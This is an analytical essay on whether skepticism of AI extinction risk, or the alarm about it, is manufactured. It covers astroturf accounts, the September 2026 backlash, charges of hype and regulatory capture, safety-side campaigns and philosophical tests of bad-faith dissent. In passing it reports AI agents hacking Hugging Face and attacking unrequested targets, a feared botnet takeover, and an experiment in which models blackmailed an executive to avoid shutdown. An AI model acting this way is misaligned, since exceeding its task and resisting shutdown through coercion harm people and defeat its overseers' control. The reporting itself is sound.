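Within days of OpenAI's public statement against astroturfing (disguising a paid campaign as a popular movement), Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind multiple anonymous accounts. This is the best-established fact in the record because the organization itself admitted it. The admission does not show who came up with John Doomer, or whether anyone at Build American AI approved the posts before they appeared.

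The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* goes further, describing the posts in its title as a deliberate attempt to incriminate critics. The text says that people affiliated with Leading the Future, including Vlasto, were almost the only ones spreading the accounts' content. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies. If its description of who shared the posts is right, Vlasto at least knew of the accounts, but liking their jokes does not show that he ordered them.

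The network had blamed a contractor before. Weeks earlier, Johnston had caught Build American AI paying a firm that used AI-generated "journalists" to disparage critics of the industry. Leading the Future said that a vendor had used the service without its knowledge and that it had ended the arrangement. That episode gave the super PAC good reason to ask its other vendors what they were doing, so ignorance is less of an excuse the second time.

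An imitation critic makes people who worry about AI look unhinged, so that others will be embarrassed to agree with them. He does this without disputing the evidence about AI. John Doomer gave the critics a bad reputation in this way, whereas the tobacco companies mostly used the reputations of respectable doctors to support their case.

Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes a larger set of false identities, more than 400 accounts that pose as ordinary people, including day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. Since November 2025 they have posted thousands of times in support of Nvidia, mainly against limits on selling chips to China. Dozens of them replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former national security official who favors such limits. The accounts also attacked Anthropic's views on AI safety and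 dismissed calls to slow AI down.

X lists about 80% of the accounts as American but warns, for nearly all of those, that the location may be wrong. Johnston traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. The network also supports one side in Sudan's civil war, so it is very unlikely to be a spontaneous crowd of Nvidia fans. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried without success to identify their source. The posts benefited Nvidia and anyone else who wanted to sell its chips, but no public evidence shows who paid for the posts.

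### The backlash of September 2026

The campaigns over elections and chips mostly did not address extinction. That changed after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. His posts about it had 173 million views by late September. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. People who disliked AI regulation now faced a warning from the industry's own leaders.

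Trump responded on September 14 with six posts on his social network. "I am the Hoax Buster", he wrote, calling it a hoax that AI would destroy the world and send robots marching into American cities. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes him as saying the fear of AI was "even wilder than the RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX, or the Global Warming Scam". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and he denounced what he called a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers.

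Calling the danger of AI a hoax means claiming that somebody made it up to deceive people, which goes further than thinking the danger is tiny. Trump offered no evidence that anyone did this. His comparison with climate change also helps him less than he intended, because he has spent years calling that well-established finding a hoax too. His use of the word therefore gives listeners little information about AI.

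Trump's posts fit Baum's definition of politicized skepticism, since he was using doubt to argue against rules, but they don't show that the industry prompted him to write them. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump's own reasons, including a race with China, a booming stock market and large building projects that he regards as his achievement. He had opposed AI regulation long before Coxon resigned. But his allies had made similar claims. Sacks had spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and in the week of Coxon's resignation he and the other hosts of the podcast All-In suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation. On the day of the posts, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at the podcast's conference, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

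Government officials then began attacking effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money and many of the people for AI safety work. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) dates the attacks by senior officials to that same week. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an online campaign of pictures and slogans that presented effective altruists as the enemy. One post from a Pentagon account, which the White House repeated, called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". By September 24, the president's allies were trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism", according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

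The government ran this campaign under its own name, so there is little need to trace who was behind it. Critics quoted in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) called it a distraction from growing public concern about AI. It certainly targeted the people warning about AI more than their warnings. Effective altruists may well have influenced some of Amodei's colleagues, but he may still be right about AI.

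### Ten thousand posts

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to answer the harder question of whether the many private accounts that joined in were following anyone's plan. With the help of AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts from X through keyword searches and identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing the research group METR, which tests AI models, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

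Johnston found that each line of attack existed before Coxon's resignation but became much more common immediately after it. Many of the most active accounts belonged to the White House, a16z, All-In, or political groups such as Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He concluded that an overlapping network of accounts tied to the industry, its political operatives and the White House had produced and amplified much of the backlash.

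The ties are mostly documented, since nobody disputes who runs the White House's account or a16z's. Coordination is an inference, and the timing is weak evidence for it. A thread with 173 million views will provoke a burst of criticism whether or not anyone organizes it, and Amodei's essay a few days later probably drew attention to METR. A hundred people who already disliked AI regulation would have produced the same surge by posting independently.

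Johnston searched for particular attacks and then studied the accounts that made them, so he also cannot say what share of all skeptical posts came from people with industry ties. He would have needed a random sample of posts about AI, including mild ones, to measure that. Some of the heaviest posters had no known connection to the industry. Johnston names Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, and Jim Stewartson, a left-wing commentator who thinks the industry invented the fear as hype. Johnston could not determine whether some other commentators had industry ties.

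He acknowledges that well-funded groups on his own side are also trying to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. His best-supported finding is that many people who accused others of running a paid influence campaign had ties to political groups themselves. These ties should embarrass them, but do not make their arguments about liability law wrong.

### What the funders' own companies say

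Exxon's internal papers were damaging because people could compare them with its advertisements. For Leading the Future, the comparison is between the network's messages and the public statements of its donors and their companies.

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error", meaning that a machine is not the sort of thing that wants to kill anybody. He has a large financial interest in saying so, but he has said it for years under his own name. To show that he is manufacturing doubt, one would need evidence that he privately believes something else, and none is public.

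OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July statement about AI advancing beyond human control, and Altman joined the calls in September for ways to pace development. In their 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, Brockman, Altman and Ilya Sutskever cited the possibility of existential risk as a reason to prepare early and proposed an international authority that could inspect the most advanced projects. Yet Brockman has become one of the largest donors to a network whose affiliates mock people for expressing the same fear.

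This could have an innocent explanation. Brockman may believe in international inspections and also think that fifty different state laws would be a mess. He told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, and a donor to a large super PAC does not necessarily read its vendors' posts. But the arrangement is convenient for OpenAI. As Teddy Schleifer of the *New York Times* observed, when an executive donates in a personal capacity, the company can disown the donation or take credit for it, depending on the audience.

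Many AI company employees also seem to disagree with the super PAC's message. In July, more than 1,000 of them endorsed the idea of pacing, according to Johnston. When Coxon resigned, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Obsolete adds that insiders already knew about this belief. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said he disliked a lot of what he had heard about Leading the Future, according to Transformer.

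This is the closest parallel so far to the tobacco chemists' reports, but it is a loose one. Coxon was describing his colleagues' beliefs, not experimental results, and people who resign in protest may be more worried than those who stay. OpenAI's leaders also talk about the danger in public, whereas R. J. Reynolds hid its carcinogens. If a lawmaker hears from OpenAI that the risk is serious, and from a group funded by OpenAI's president that only doomers think so, she has at least heard both messages. To find out whether the company meant her to believe the second, an investigator would need Build American AI's donor list, its instructions to its vendors and anything Lehane wrote to Vlasto, none of which is public.

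## Testing the opposite charge, that the alarm is manufactured

Many critics accuse AI companies of spreading fear of superintelligence because it helps them. Some say the warnings advertise how powerful the product is. Others say the warnings distract the public from harm that AI is already doing, or help the biggest companies win rules that keep competitors out. Critics often make these charges together, but each needs its own evidence, since a warning could increase sales without distracting anyone from present harm.

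### Amodei's call to slow down

The accusations multiplied in September 2026 after *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which the head of Anthropic asked his own industry to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had started helping to build its successors, and progress had been drastically faster since about that summer. He was also alarmed that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

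Amodei wanted AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and he wanted those countries' governments to seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe.

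Two days later, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the idea was gaining support from other heads of large AI companies. Elon Musk's support was surprising because he had called Coxon's resignation thread a "psyop" only days earlier, according to *Who Is Manufacturing Our AI Anxiety?* (2026) on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

Amodei acknowledged that people had already accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture for supporting regulation. But he also promised that his proposal for coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suspicious readers could cite to support those accusations.

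### Warnings as advertising

*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the best case for the advertising charge. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that companies with such enormous valuations have to sell something extraordinary, and nothing sounds more so than a technology that could end civilization. A machine capable of that, he writes, "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio answers that a warning can be true and still work as advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it. He also cites the open letter of March 2023, in which Musk and others called for a moratorium on more powerful AI. The alarm did not scare off investors, who put hundreds of billions of dollars into the industry over the next three and a half years.

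Other critics go further and say the alarm is planned. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, writes of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories about rogue AI agents win press coverage and impress investors. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

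Serazio is probably right that frightening predictions make AI sound powerful. But an honest warning would too, so this effect doesn't help a listener decide whether to believe a warning. The claim that somebody planned the alarm is easier to test.

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to refute that claim in October 2026. He first cited experts with nothing to sell, pointing to the widespread worry in Grace's 2024 survey, most of whose respondents were academics. He also cited people who had given up jobs or money to speak, which participants in an advertising campaign do not usually do. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received his first stock options, according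 to an Axios report cited by Huxiu.

Alexander's experts are a little less independent than he suggests. He describes Hinton as unaffiliated with any major AI company, which became true only when Hinton resigned, and many computer science professors have taken money from technology companies. But an old grant from Google gives a professor little reason to help Anthropic sell shares. O'Donovan also found that company researchers were more likely to call public worry excessive, which fits Alexander's view.

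He then looked at what company leaders had said before they had companies. In October 2013, before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long debate about the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about it at length. Amodei did not work in technology then. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped rival AI organizations would cooperate on safety. These records are more useful than anything he writes today, because he had no AI models to sell in 2013. They make it very unlikely that he invented the fear for Anthropic's benefit.

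They cannot explain why Amodei became so much more outspoken just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Analysts and former government evaluators quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the companies were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms for their own safety rules. The article adds that both companies used Coxon's post to present themselves as cautious leaders when they needed fresh capital. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. Amodei's explanation is that AI changed over the summer. The Hugging Face attack did happen in July, but the events that alarmed him and the share sale came so close together that the timing alone cannot show which prompted him to speak out more.

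Alexander's last reply is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". A company that calls its product potentially lethal invites regulation, lawsuits and nervous customers, and no tobacco company promoted its cigarettes by saying they were strong enough to kill. But warnings that hurt the industry as a whole could still help one company, because people who are afraid of AI in general may prefer to buy it from the company with the best reputation for safety.

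Amodei says openly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that this reputation helps Anthropic recruit. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, so that those companies will copy it, and he calls this a "race to the top". He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which, if true, would be stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay.

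### Rules that suit the company asking for them

The capture charge can be true even if no one is lying. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), its most careful advocate, thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but does not say the same of Altman or Musk. He objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei could revise them whenever they got in the company's way. He adds that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

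Real fear can even be a reason to seek an advantage. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued this against Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people who think their AI company is endangering the world should leave it and tell everyone why. Alexander opposes SURA and wants to keep open another plan, in which the more careful companies race ahead, build very powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin replied that in practice openly domineering technologists want the same thing, and that both groups believe they are the good people and should therefore build it first.

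Amodei rejects that description of his strategy. He says his "race to the top" does not mean building safe AI before others can build the unsafe kind. But he admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Someone who believes this has a sincere reason to want Anthropic to win.

Karpf's most detailed objection is to the evaluators. Banks have government supervisors working inside them, as Amodei pointed out, but only because the law requires it. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic. He has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply for one of those jobs, and one who earned the same would depend on people with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that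 was supposed to check Enron's books.

Amodei had already asked governments to require evaluators at other companies. In November he went further and outlined a law that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. This proposal answers the complaint that he wants the industry to police itself, though evaluators could still depend on the company's money under such a law. By then Anthropic had begun working with evaluators, and according to Amodei a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

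Nobody has measured how such rules would affect Anthropic's business, but the likely costs and benefits are not hard to work out. The table combines Amodei's proposals with those in Anthropic's announcements of February and July 2026.

| Proposed rule | Likely cost to Anthropic | Possible benefit to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Required testing of the most powerful models, with public results | More scrutiny and slower releases | Rivals would have to pay for work Anthropic already does |
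| Government power to block a dangerous model | It could lose an important product | Small, unless officials favored it over rivals |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders would see its mistakes | Customers and investors might trust it more |
| Limits on the pace of progress | It would give up some speed | A leading company could keep its lead at less expense |
| Tighter export controls on AI chips | Very little | Chinese rivals would have less computing power |
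| Curbs on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) | Very little | Rivals would find its models harder to copy |

The familiar version of the capture charge, that big companies use regulation to overload start-ups with paperwork, fits these proposals poorly. Anthropic said in February that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models and would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". Lawfare, a legal analysis site, also notes that Amodei has repeatedly expressed concern for small companies not working at the frontier. However, any start-up that caught up with Anthropic would lose the exemption.

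Export controls and curbs on distillation would hamper Anthropic's competitors while placing almost no burden on Anthropic. Its advice deserves the most suspicion on these two proposals, although there are national security arguments for both. Its support for letting the government block model releases is harder to explain as self-interest, since the first model blocked might be its own. Lawmakers can accept some of Anthropic's proposals and reject others, and they could have the government pay the evaluators.

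Critics of government make a related argument about how fear affects the market. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), by Matthew Petti, contends that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. That could happen even if nobody intended it.

OpenAI's president and the founders of a16z have funded Leading the Future, which fought some of the rules that Anthropic supports. This suggests that the alarm is not a plot by the whole industry to win favorable rules, since one would expect the industry to fund such a plot together. Anthropic alone could still be seeking an advantage.

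### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again "deprioritizing" dangers that exist today. Her example was military AI, which already helps to kill people. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors similarly urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how to assess extreme risks.

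The British policy writer Geoff Mulgan describes distraction as a deliberate strategy by AI companies, with seven moves, in *The AI distraction machine* (2026). One is to issue vague statements about extinction every few years, which keep journalists and politicians from thinking about facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright. Another is to praise regulation in public and lobby against it in private. Mulgan's account conflicts with the capture charge, because the companies he describes want no real rules, while the company Karpf describes wants rules that suit it. Both accounts could be right about different companies, but they can't both be right about the same company and the same law.

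The best evidence for distraction concerns governments. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strongest obligations on developers of very large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks. He says laws on workplace surveillance remained inadequate. But he acknowledges that the order also dealt with civil rights and labor, and that the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms. It is also unclear whether lawmakers would have done more for warehouse workers without the warnings about extinction.

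It is easier to test whether the stories distract ordinary people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated various dangers.

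The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the first study, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation or job losses, also rose, by 0.18 points. They should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. Participants in the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

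One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated how much immediate harms would matter if they happened 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. When they repeated the question in the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, indistinguishable from zero, so the drop in the second study was probably due to chance.

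The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people less concerned about present harms. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because a survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, but a parliamentary committee has limited time to deal with them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, draws the same distinction and considers the effect on funding and regulators' attention unresolved. Participants in the experiments also answered two years before Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay, when extinction was in the news much less.

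People who want the public to worry about AI have their own reasons to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find out how to mobilize the public. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more than messages about extinction. At least one large campaign against unregulated AI has used those first three themes.

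### Who pays for the warnings

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 moratorium letter, announced a campaign called "Protect What's Human". Huxiu reports that the campaign had an initial budget of up to $8 million to promote stricter regulation of advanced AI in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Its two main advertisements showed farmers, carpenters, children and young parents. The campaign also quoted Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. A public relations firm recruited workers, teachers, veterans and parents to make paid videos, regardless of how many followers they had.

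Huxiu objects that a campaign can use true stories to gain power, and that paying ordinary people makes a message look more spontaneous than it is. This criticism is fair, and it applies equally to the influencers whom Build American AI paid to talk about China. Unlike Build American AI, the institute announced its campaign and budget. It also did the reverse of the distraction Mulgan describes, because it used harm that had already happened to win support for rules on future AI.

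Other groups pay established video makers. The British nonprofit ControlAI has sponsored videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, but one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views and a sponsored episode of the science show *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, advertised in June 2026 for a social media manager who would recruit video makers and "build the amplifier network", Huxiu reports. These groups are plainly running organized campaigns, but it would be unreasonable to expect people who sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone to keep quiet about it.

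The German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder described a more troubling offer in a video on September 5, 2026. According to Huxiu, a lobbying agency that would not name its client offered her a large sum to tell viewers that AI was about to destroy humanity. The agency had already written the script, which specified what papers to cite and how frightened to look. She refused. She also said that other people pay for optimistic videos about AI, and that most such deals stay secret. A blog that disputes mainstream climate science carried her story the next day in *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us* (Worrall, 2026).

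If Hossenfelder's description is accurate, the offer is the clearest attempt on public record to manufacture alarm, since the client wanted to dictate what a scientist said while concealing its own role. But only she has described the offer, and nobody can trace the money without the agency's name or the script. The client might have been a safety group, a company or someone else.

A campaign can also exaggerate a danger without inventing anything. In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI models learned that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Two of the models used blackmail 96% of the time. Huxiu points out that the researchers had deliberately closed off almost every legitimate alternative, that no model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflict of goals, and that Anthropic had never seen such behavior in real use. The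 company stated these limits in its report, but many headlines and short videos left them out, so viewers who heard only the 96% figure came away with a false idea of how AI normally behaves.

### Public First and its donors

The most expensive political effort on this side is Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. According to the July announcement, neither gift can be used to influence an election, a condition not mentioned in the February announcement.

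The restriction is less strict than it sounds, because Public First Action is also linked to political committees that work on elections. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) mentions two at the time of the first gift, one Democratic and one Republican. A week later the Democratic one was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Even if none of that money came from Anthropic, a group that receives $20 million for public education can spend more of its other money on candidates.

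Some of Anthropic's staff have made political donations themselves. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported Amodei's personal gift in July. InternetUA's *Anthropic and OpenAI Invest Almost $30 Million in US Elections* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the total from Amodei and five employees at more than $2.2 million.

Like Build American AI, the nonprofit is a dark-money group, and most of its donors other than Anthropic are harder to identify. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and at most a quarter of that came from Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic's money together with that of its opponents, more than $180 million in all, as spending by an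 industry that wants to choose its own regulators.

Most of the nonprofit's message is about issues other than extinction. Its co-founder Chris Stewart described its aims as protecting children, defending workers and keeping advanced technology from China. Voters might learn very little about superintelligence from its advertisements, or from Leading the Future's.

Philanthropists have influenced the debate for longer than the super PACs have. O'Sullivan argues that fear of superintelligence has spread because effective altruists backed it with money and access to power, not because experts broadly agree that it is the most urgent problem. They funded research, set up organizations in universities, and encouraged supporters to take jobs in government and AI companies. Donors could favor researchers who are already worried, much like the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's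 team described. The number of institutes that study the danger is therefore a poor measure of how serious it is. But the funding does not easily explain why so many of the AI researchers in Grace's survey see a real chance of disaster, since few of them work on safety.

### The tobacco comparison in reverse

Critics of AI hype also use the history of tobacco, but they compare the cigarette makers to the companies that boast about AI. *We've been here before!* (Guest, 2026) argues that AI companies are probably misleading the public knowingly to sell their products, and that they pay for friendly research as the tobacco companies did. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) starts with the cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel. It argues that AI companies defend themselves by flooding the public with possible future dangers, rather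 than by sowing doubt about a danger as the tobacco industry did.

Guest and Baum can both be right, because a company can exaggerate what its product does and also play down its harms. Kayser-Bril's version needs stronger evidence. The equivalent of the tobacco chemists' reports would be a memo in which an executive who warns about extinction admits to not believing the warning. The critics have not produced such a memo.

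The closest thing to evidence that the alarm is manufactured is a story from OpenAI in 2017, which Alexander takes from the *New Yorker*. Amodei had hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how AI companies might form a coalition to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. He remembers that Greg Brockman kept returning instead to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

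## Telling manufactured doubt from sincere disagreement

Outsiders can rarely tell what Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang or any other executive privately believes about superintelligence. Philosophers of science had the same problem when they studied tobacco and climate change. Several of them have tried to define harmful dissent without relying on what the dissenter privately thinks. They use "dissent" to mean objecting to a conclusion that most experts accept.

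### Bad faith, broken rules and other people's risks

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, once offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the IPCC's fourth report. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, found it surprisingly hard to say what was wrong with this apparent attempt to buy a conclusion, because scientists often set out to get a particular result and many also want money or fame. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that such motives can help a field by encouraging people to try different lines of research.

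Under a stricter test of bad faith, only people who care about nothing except money or politics would be condemned. Biddle and Leuschner think such people probably do harm science, since they have little reason not to skew their methods. But it is extremely hard to show that a scientist has no other motive, and sincere people, such as believers in conspiracy theories, can do the same damage.

Breaches of scientific norms are easier to check than motives. Biddle and Leuschner give the example of bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that resembles the hormone estrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link to health harms, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some industry researchers used a strain of rat that hardly responds to estrogen. Toxicologists have an explicit rule against this, so a critic can point to the breach without knowing the researchers'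 motives.

The choice of rat also affected who was more likely to be harmed by a mistake. Researchers can wrongly conclude that a chemical is harmful or wrongly conclude that it is safe, and guarding against one error usually makes the other more likely. Philosophers call the danger of such errors inductive risk. Using insensitive rats protected the manufacturers by making a false alarm less likely, but it also made the study more likely to miss a real danger to the public.

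Biddle and Leuschner combine these ideas into four conditions. Dissent from a hypothesis harms the growth of knowledge if all of them hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research breaches established standards.
3. The research protects producers from the costs of error at the public's expense.
4. Those costs fall largely on different people.

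Severe consequences matter because they give powerful people a reason to spread bad research. In 2005 a congressman demanded that Michael Mann, who had helped draw a famous graph of past temperatures, hand over his computer code, his funding sources and a history of his research. Mann had to hire lawyers, which took time away from studying the climate. Someone who broke the rules of research to dispute Einstein's account of simultaneity would also be doing bad science, but physicists wouldn't have to defend relativity before Congress as a result.

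### Disputes staged for the public

In *Controversy Over Uncertainty*, the rhetoric scholar Ceccarelli defines a manufactured controversy as one that somebody invents for a public audience when experts have little or no disagreement about the science. She compared doubts about global warming, doubts that HIV causes AIDS, and the campaign to teach intelligent design (the idea that living things had a designer) alongside evolution. In each case, campaigners found a few dissenting scientists and relied on the public's belief that a fair debate has two sides. Mainstream scientists looked dogmatic if they refused to debate, but if they agreed to, they made the two sides seem equally strong.

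Scholars usually rely on a leaked plan, such as Brown & Williamson's memo about doubt, to prove that someone staged a dispute, and less often on inconsistent statements. As president of South Africa, Thabo Mbeki refused to distribute HIV drugs, citing supposed uncertainty about what caused AIDS. Before he took office, he had argued that patients should get even unproven drugs because it was unethical to wait for certainty. Ceccarelli takes the reversal as a sign that he was looking for a way to cut spending.

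Furman offers another explanation in her review of *The Fight against Doubt*. She says Mbeki suspected mainstream scientists of at least implicit racism, so he gathered evidence himself and consulted scientists outside the mainstream. The policy led to 330,000 avoidable deaths whichever account is right, but if Furman is right, he may have believed what he said. Because people also change their minds, a contradiction between two statements is only a reason to investigate further.

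### The argument that no test works

De Melo-Martín and Intemann conclude in *The Fight Against Doubt* that every proposed test for bad dissent is flawed, because each either lets some of it through or excludes some useful dissent. For example, a rule against people with financial stakes would also exclude some defenders of mainstream science. Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri had a stake in alternative energy while he chaired the IPCC.

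De Melo-Martín and Intemann make similar objections to the other tests. A test that looks for dissent favoring producers misses doubts about vaccines and HIV drugs, which hurt the companies that make those products. A test based on scientific standards is hard to apply when the two sides disagree about whether anyone has broken them. The philosopher Helen Longino expects dissenters to respond to criticism, but somebody has to judge whether a response is good enough and when the other scientists may stop replying. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather make scientific institutions more trustworthy, because bad dissent does little harm where people trust mainstream science.

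Biddle and Leuschner have a partial defense, since they never claimed their conditions would catch every harmful case. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, accepts this but thinks that missing such clear cases makes the conditions much less useful. He proposes three replacement conditions, each enough to condemn dissent on its own: the dissent comes from a politically illegitimate process, such as massive lobbying; it distributes the harm from errors unfairly; or it uses a standard of evidence so strict or so loose that the research cannot produce meaningful results.

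The condition about evidence is the most useful. Miller describes an industry researcher who fed ladybugs corn genetically modified to kill rootworms. After eight days, nearly all the ladybugs had died. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe for ladybugs. A reader can see that the second experiment was designed to miss the deaths without knowing who employed the researcher.

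The conditions about fairness and legitimacy are harder to use, because people who disagree about regulation will usually disagree about what is fair. These conditions also don't show whether a claim is true. Miller replies that researchers' value judgments affect what they accept as true, so flawed values produce flawed findings. That is plausible when deciding how many false alarms to tolerate in a drug trial, but whether a superintelligence would kill people doesn't depend on how much anyone spent on lobbying.

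In *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, Le Bihan and Amadi (2017) argue that dissent damages knowledge through skewed research that somebody spreads effectively to the public. Hidden agendas and severe consequences are, in their view, neither necessary nor sufficient for that damage. An investigator can look for skewed research and its effective spread without knowing anyone's motives.

Elliott, in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, thinks such tests work in clear cases but not in contested ones. Some observers see the dispute over chemicals such as bisphenol A as another tobacco campaign, while others think the dissenters deserve a hearing, so the two groups would also disagree about whether the dissenters had failed Miller's tests. Elliott recommends identifying the value judgments behind the dispute. Furman doubts that ordinary people can do this in technical fields.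 Her example is the measurement of consumer prices. Statisticians have to decide how much weight to give each household's spending, and few people outside economics would notice that choice.

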